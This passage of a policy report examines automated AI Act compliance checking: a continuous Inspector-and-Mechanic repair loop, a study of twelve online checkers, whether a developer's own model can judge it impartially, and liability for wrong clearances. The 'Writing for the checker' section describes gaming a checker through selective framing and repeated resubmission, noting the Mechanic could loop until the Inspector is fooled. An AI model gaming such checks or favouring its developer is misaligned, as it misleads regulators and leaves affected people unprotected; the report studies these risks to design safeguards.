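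That incentive may be weak for the companies best placed to build the tool, because a company with one of the strongest models might also be subject to the law and so benefit from a delay. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest measures that could help others build it, including subsidised computing power, advance commitments to buy the product, and early access to restricted AI. A legislature could also set a date by which the law would take effect even without the tool, though companies would then lose the guarantee of low costs.

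### A checker that runs all the time

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want software to check and repair AI systems continuously. Marino also led the work on AIReg-Bench. The design has two parts, an Inspector that finds breaches and a Mechanic that fixes them:

1. The Inspector receives current information about the AI system, including its data, test results, logs and documentation.
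2. If it finds a breach, it identifies the faulty component and the legal provision at issue.
3. The Mechanic changes the data, code, model or documentation.
4. The Inspector checks the system again, and the cycle repeats until the system passes.

For SafeRoute, the Inspector might report that the training data breaches Article 10 because it underrepresents the suburbs. The Mechanic could then obtain more suburban incident reports and retrain the model.

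Marino and Lane argue that people can't assess compliance fast enough, because a modern AI system may combine dozens of models and change again before an assessor has finished. However, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. Changes to a continuously learning system don't count if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment. Constant checks would be more useful for continuing duties, such as managing risks throughout a system's life.

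They consider a wrong clearance the more serious error, since it stops the Mechanic from making a necessary repair and can lead to fines or harm. A false alarm causes an unnecessary repair, which could break something that complied before.

The design depends on better evidence than technical documentation provides. Marino and Lane want the Inspector to have access to all information relevant to the law and to be able to verify information from untrusted suppliers. Verifying a supplier's training data without direct access to it is still an open research problem. Marino and Lane also note that existing tools examine either documents and logs or models and datasets, and nobody has yet combined the two.

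They propose testing an Inspector on a collection of complete AI systems, each with its data, code, model and logs, in which human experts have identified the breaches. This would be a much more realistic test than AIReg-Bench's five-paragraph excerpts, but it would be much more expensive, and companies would have to hand over some of their most valuable secrets.

Marino and Lane concede that the whole approach is in doubt if compliance has real grey areas. The disagreement among AIReg-Bench's experts suggests that such areas exist. Where experts disagree, someone has to choose an interpretation to give the Mechanic a stopping point.

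### What existing checkers produce

Companies can already use online tools intended to check compliance with the AI Act, such as the twelve that Tao and colleagues examined. Ten of these use fixed rules or other methods without AI, and the other two are AI chat assistants. The study therefore describes the available tools and does not measure what the best current models could do.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each main category under the Act: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. They ran all six through the eight tools that use questionnaires, none of which uses AI, and produced 48 reports.

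| Element of the report | Tools that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Level of risk | 8 |
| Legal duties | 8 |
| Legal reasons for the result | 5 |
| Instructions on what to do next | 5 |
| The user's role | 4 |
| Whether the law treats the product as a model or a system | 2 |

Leaving out the user's role is a serious gap because duties depend on it. The provider of a CV-screening tool has to write the technical documentation and assess conformity, while an employer that uses the tool has to oversee and monitor it. If a report only classifies the tool as "high-risk", it may list duties the employer can't perform and omit the ones it has.

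The advice is often vague. In the average report, 65% of sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is appropriate, because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often don't identify the missing fact or explain how it would change the result. Tao and colleagues also found 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", of which 168 gave no instructions. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty without explaining how to meet it.

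None of the twelve tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One tool classed a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification", although the ban applies to a narrower set of uses. A user with a lawful system of this kind had to give a false answer to continue.

The researchers' warning about a false sense of compliance is plausible, since the most popular tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. However, they did not observe how companies use the reports. The study also gives no error rate, because they did not establish a correct legal answer for every report.

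Given the same scenario and prompt, one of the chat assistants wrongly answered "prohibited" when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly answered "high-risk" when it ran on GPT-5. Both models are now old, but the example shows that a tool's verdict can change when its owner replaces the underlying model. Anyone who relies on a verdict should record which model version produced it.

### When the developer's own model is the judge

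A regulator that used Claude to review Anthropic's safety framework, or GPT-6 Astra to review OpenAI's, would rely on a product of the company under review. The developer trains the model, can update it, and has an interest in the result. No published study seems to have tested whether models judge their own developers more leniently. Researchers could test this by giving a model copies of one framework that differ only in the company's name.

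Where the law lets a company assess its own high-risk system, as it does for most such systems, the company's model would be no less independent than its staff. This argument for automation doesn't apply to reviews that are meant to be done by an outsider.

Marino and Lane suggest that the developer run the Mechanic part of their system and that an auditor or regulator run the Inspector. The auditor would still need a model. A rival company that supplies one may also have an interest in the outcome, and the company under review may refuse to let a competitor's service process its confidential files. Models from different companies also tend to make many of the same mistakes.

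A regulator could instead run an open model on its own computers. This would keep the files confidential and prevent the developer from changing the model unnoticed. The regulator would have to test the model carefully first, because some open models accepted nearly any one-sided argument in tests on court cases.

O'Keefe and Frazier recommend approving several vendors, mainly to keep prices down. This would add independence only if the vendors used different models, and competing compliance services may send their questions to the same model.

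### Writing for the checker

Once companies know which tool will assess their documents, they can adapt the documents to it. Tao and colleagues describe users who might leave out facts, choose ambiguous descriptions, or keep questioning a chat assistant until it gives a better answer. None of these tactics requires an outright lie, and different framing alone may change some verdicts.

Repeated attempts make even a fairly accurate checker easy to pass. Suppose it wrongly clears 5% of faulty files, and each new version of a file has an independent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of $n$ versions passes is

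$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The chance of at least one wrongful approval is 40% after ten attempts and 64% after 20. In practice a checker may repeat the same correct verdict, which would lower these figures, but a company that learns from each rejection may have a higher chance of approval. Marino and Lane's Mechanic could create this problem without anyone intending it, since its task is to keep changing the system until the Inspector finds nothing wrong.

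O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to a company that misled or knowingly manipulated the checker. The AI Office can fine companies for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These penalties deter false statements better than they deter selective emphasis, which is hard to prove and may be lawful.

A regulator could require companies to keep every version of a document they submit to an automated checker, along with each verdict. Twenty versions with only small changes in wording would then be a reason to inspect. The regulator could also use a different model for its own review, without disclosing which one. The legal standard would have to stay public, because companies need to know what the law requires.

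### Who answers for a wrong clearance

Many existing checkers carry disclaimers that their results are information only and that users should seek professional advice. The user therefore stays responsible. This is consistent with the AI Act's reliance on providers, but it gives the checker's maker little reason to prevent mistakes.

O’Keefe and Frazier consider giving some legal weight to an approved checker's verdict. Their options differ greatly in who would bear the cost of an error:

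| Benefit for a company that uses an approved checker properly | Effect if the checker is wrong |
|---|---|
| Fewer or less intrusive inspections | The regulator is less likely to discover the breach |
| A presumption of compliance that the regulator can rebut | The regulator has to prove the breach |
| Conclusive proof that the company took reasonable care | People harmed by the system can't sue for negligence |

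The last option would be hard to justify with present evidence. It would make victims bear the losses when a tool they didn't choose misjudged documents they had never seen. A presumption that the regulator can rebut is safer, provided that the regulator keeps checking for violations. Fewer inspections would also mean fewer chances to discover that the checker is faulty, so some inspections of its users should be random.

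The EU's arrangement for notified bodies could serve as a model for overseeing automated checkers. When the Commission has to arrange an outside assessment, a notified body does it on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly. An automated checker would need an organisation that answers for its errors and an authority that can stop its use. O'Keefe and Frazier don't settle who should pay when a company uses an approved checker honestly and the checker is wrong.

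### Keeping people who can check the checker

Ohm expects AI to replace compliance experts soon. But nearly every test of a model's verdicts relies on experts for the correct answers, and those answers go out of date when a court interprets the law or a new standard appears. If junior lawyers no longer review ordinary files, there may eventually be too few senior lawyers to notice that a model has become unreliable.

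Automation could also take over routine work, leaving experts more time for hard cases. Checking a random sample takes far fewer people than reading every file. The July 2026 amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources and lets the office appoint outside experts for the AI systems it supervises. Reviewers may still lose a skill they seldom use, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens.

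An office could set aside some ordinary files for people to judge without a model. This would cost more than automating everything, but it would keep the reviewers in practice and produce new labels for testing the model.

Ohm also warns that if legislators assume software will handle the details, they may write laws too complex for people to understand. Even an experienced lawyer could then struggle to tell whether an automated verdict was right. Ohm therefore urges legislators to keep laws understandable to people.

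### Sorting, a second opinion and a binding verdict

How much these objections matter depends on what an office does with the verdict:

| Use of the model's verdict | What happens to a breach that the model misses |
|---|---|
| Deciding which files people read first | A person reads the file later, or never if time runs out |
| Second opinion beside a person's own verdict | The person may still catch it |
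| Binding verdict | It continues until someone complains or inspects |

Sorting files for review requires the least accuracy. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 files, 50 of which contain a breach, and has time to read 200. If it picks files at random, it will find about ten breaches, assuming its staff recognise every breach they see. If a model's ranking places 40 of the 50 among the first 200, the regulator will find 40. The same model would be a poor choice for binding verdicts because it misses a fifth of the breaches. Even when sorting, the regulator should read some low-ranked files, or companies will learn that nobody reads the files the model ranks low.

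Using a model for a second opinion saves no reading time, because a person still judges every file. Its value depends on whether the model flags breaches that the person misses. If a lawyer misses 15% of breaches and the model flags half of those, the two together miss 7.5%. The lawyer should record a verdict before seeing the model's, and someone else should examine the disagreements.

A binding verdict also has to satisfy legal safeguards. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Union's amendment requires the office to send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the law. The company can see the file, subject to limits on confidential material, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. The office also has to publish the main content of its decision. A model could draft the findings, but its explanation is of little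 use to the company if it doesn't reflect why the model reached its verdict.

These safeguards protect companies from being wrongly found in breach but do nothing about companies that are wrongly cleared. An office that let a model issue binding clearances would have to look for wrong clearances itself.

The AI Office can also go beyond the documents by entering a company's premises, questioning its staff, and ordering access to the AI system. A language model's verdict on the documentation could help the office decide where to use these powers, but an inspection might reveal facts that the company left out of the documentation.

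No AI regulator seems to have published an account of using a language model to reach compliance verdicts. The Commission's online compliance checker, one of the twelve that Tao and colleagues studied, uses fixed rules instead. The checker's reports state the user's role and duties but lack instructions and legal reasons, and 83% of their sentences are hedged.

The July 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool, for organisations that have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights. It also lets authorities that protect those rights obtain companies' documentation in machine-readable form through the market regulator. This format would make it easier to run a model over many files, though the amendment doesn't require anyone to do so.
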